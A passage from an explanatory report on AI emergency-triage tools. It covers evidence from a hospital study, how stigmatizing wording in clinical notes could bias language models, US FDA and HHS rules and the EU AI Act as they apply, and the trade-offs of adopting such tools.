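This was not a randomized trial, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the improvement. Several of the economic study's authors work for Danaher, which makes the tool. Faster care also isn't necessarily safer, and moving many patients to less urgent levels is a benefit only if few of them turn out to be seriously ill. Cheng's summary is encouraging on this point because it reports more accurate detection of critical-care patients.

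The study didn't test wording, which can have little effect on the tool because its inputs are age, sex, how the patient arrived, five vital signs, the chief complaint and active medical problems. The tool doesn't use the narrative part of a note, where words like "insists" and "supposedly" would appear. A clinician's judgment of the patient could still affect the tool through the problem list, for example as a diagnosis code for noncompliance. A hospital that plans to have a language model read whole notes therefore can't rely on the study's good results.

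### What the rules require

As of December 2026, US and EU rules cover many AI triage systems, but none of the three sets below requires a paired-wording test.

In the United States, the FDA regulates some decision support software as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software is exempt if it meets four criteria:

- it doesn't analyze medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements
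- it displays or analyzes medical information
- it supports a health professional's decision instead of replacing it
- the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation

The FDA published its current interpretation on January 29, 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. According to the National Law Review, the agency no longer treats time pressure as a reason to fail the third criterion. Time pressure is still a reason to fail the fourth, because a professional who must act at once can't properly check the software's reasoning. The FDA's examples of regulated devices include an alarm for sepsis and a program that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient. A language model that ranks emergency patients would probably count as a device too. So would software that advises patients directly, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some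 of that software.

Software for less urgent decisions can fall outside active regulatory oversight. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that uses written findings to recommend conservative care or a surgeon for patients with chronic back pain, as long as a professional reviews the advice. Sorting rheumatology referrals is a similar task, and a dismissive letter affected the models that Omar and colleagues tested on it.

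For exempt software, the FDA recommends that developers describe the required inputs and their quality, summarize the validation studies and identify groups for which performance is untested or highly variable. Developers could report wording tests under these headings, but the guidance is not binding and does not mention such tests. Its standard for independent review is also about whether a professional can understand the basis for a recommendation, so a doctor who reads the same biased note as the model could meet it.

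The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has separate rules on discrimination, and § 92.210 of its *Notice of Final Rule* (2024) applies them to tools that support decisions about patient care. The section covers software and, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* points out, even paper flowcharts for triage. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify such tools and reduce the risk of discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. They had to comply by May 1, 2025, but the American College of Radiology warned at the time that changed priorities and a reorganization at HHS had made enforcement uncertain.

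HHS has since narrowed its enforcement. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* describes a June 2, 2026, notice that followed a court ruling against parts of the rule. The ruling concerns gender identity and appears to leave the duty in place for race, age and disability.

Stigmatizing wording is not a protected characteristic, but if a hospital's notes express doubt about Black patients more often, a model that reacts to doubt could put them at a disadvantage. A wording test could help the hospital find out. The rule doesn't list homelessness as a protected characteristic either, so it gives hospitals less reason to check the results for homeless patients, whose notes have some of the highest rates of harsh language.

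The European Union's AI Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) place systems that prioritize emergency patients without making a clinical assessment under Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses. They place medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale under the rules for regulated products instead. A language model that judges severity from a note would often count as a medical device.

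Neither set of high-risk obligations applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, postponed them, partly because the technical standards to help companies comply were late. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission planned to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026.

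The act will require companies to look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination. A wording effect that delays care for seriously ill patients seems to qualify, but whether companies have to test for it may depend on the missing standards. The July regulation makes one part of the protocol easier by letting hospitals that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias when this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards.

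### Wait, or go ahead?

A hospital might wait to use a language model that reads whole notes because nobody has shown how one affects real patients whose notes contain stigmatizing language. A model also repeats the same error on every shift in every hospital that uses it, whereas a nurse's prejudice affects the patients she sees. An update can change the model's behavior suddenly. But hospitals have a financial reason to move quickly. Levin and colleagues estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million with the triage tool under one method of counting costs, but only $0.9 million under another.

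The case against waiting is that patients already face biased triage. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, points out that 176,131 patients were undertriaged in the Californian audit by Sax and colleagues. Nurses undertriaged Black patients about 19% more often than White patients, and initially gave the most urgent rating to only about two-thirds of the people who needed a lifesaving intervention. Basu isn't arguing for rapid adoption, however. He worries that software will fail patients who can't describe their illness in terms it recognizes, such as a woman who says only that she feels "just off".

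A fair test would therefore compare nurses using the system with nurses working alone, including on patients with stigmatizing notes. In Wong and Wong's sample, the AI system recognized 124 of 130 high-risk patients (95.4%) and the nurses recognized 117 (90.0%). If stigmatizing wording lowered the system's rate by a net 4 percentage points, as in the sample-size example, it would recognize about 91% of high-risk patients with such notes. Its advantage over the nurses would almost disappear for those patients, unless the wording also made the nurses less accurate. No study has measured the wording's effect on both the system and nurses using the same notes.

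A hospital could let a language model raise a patient's urgency but not lower it. Stigmatizing wording could still keep the model from warning about a patient, but it couldn't make the model move the patient below the level the nurse had chosen. This restriction would increase overtriage, so other patients would wait longer. The hospital would also lose much of the benefit the tool had in the three US departments, where its main effect was to move patients to less urgent levels.
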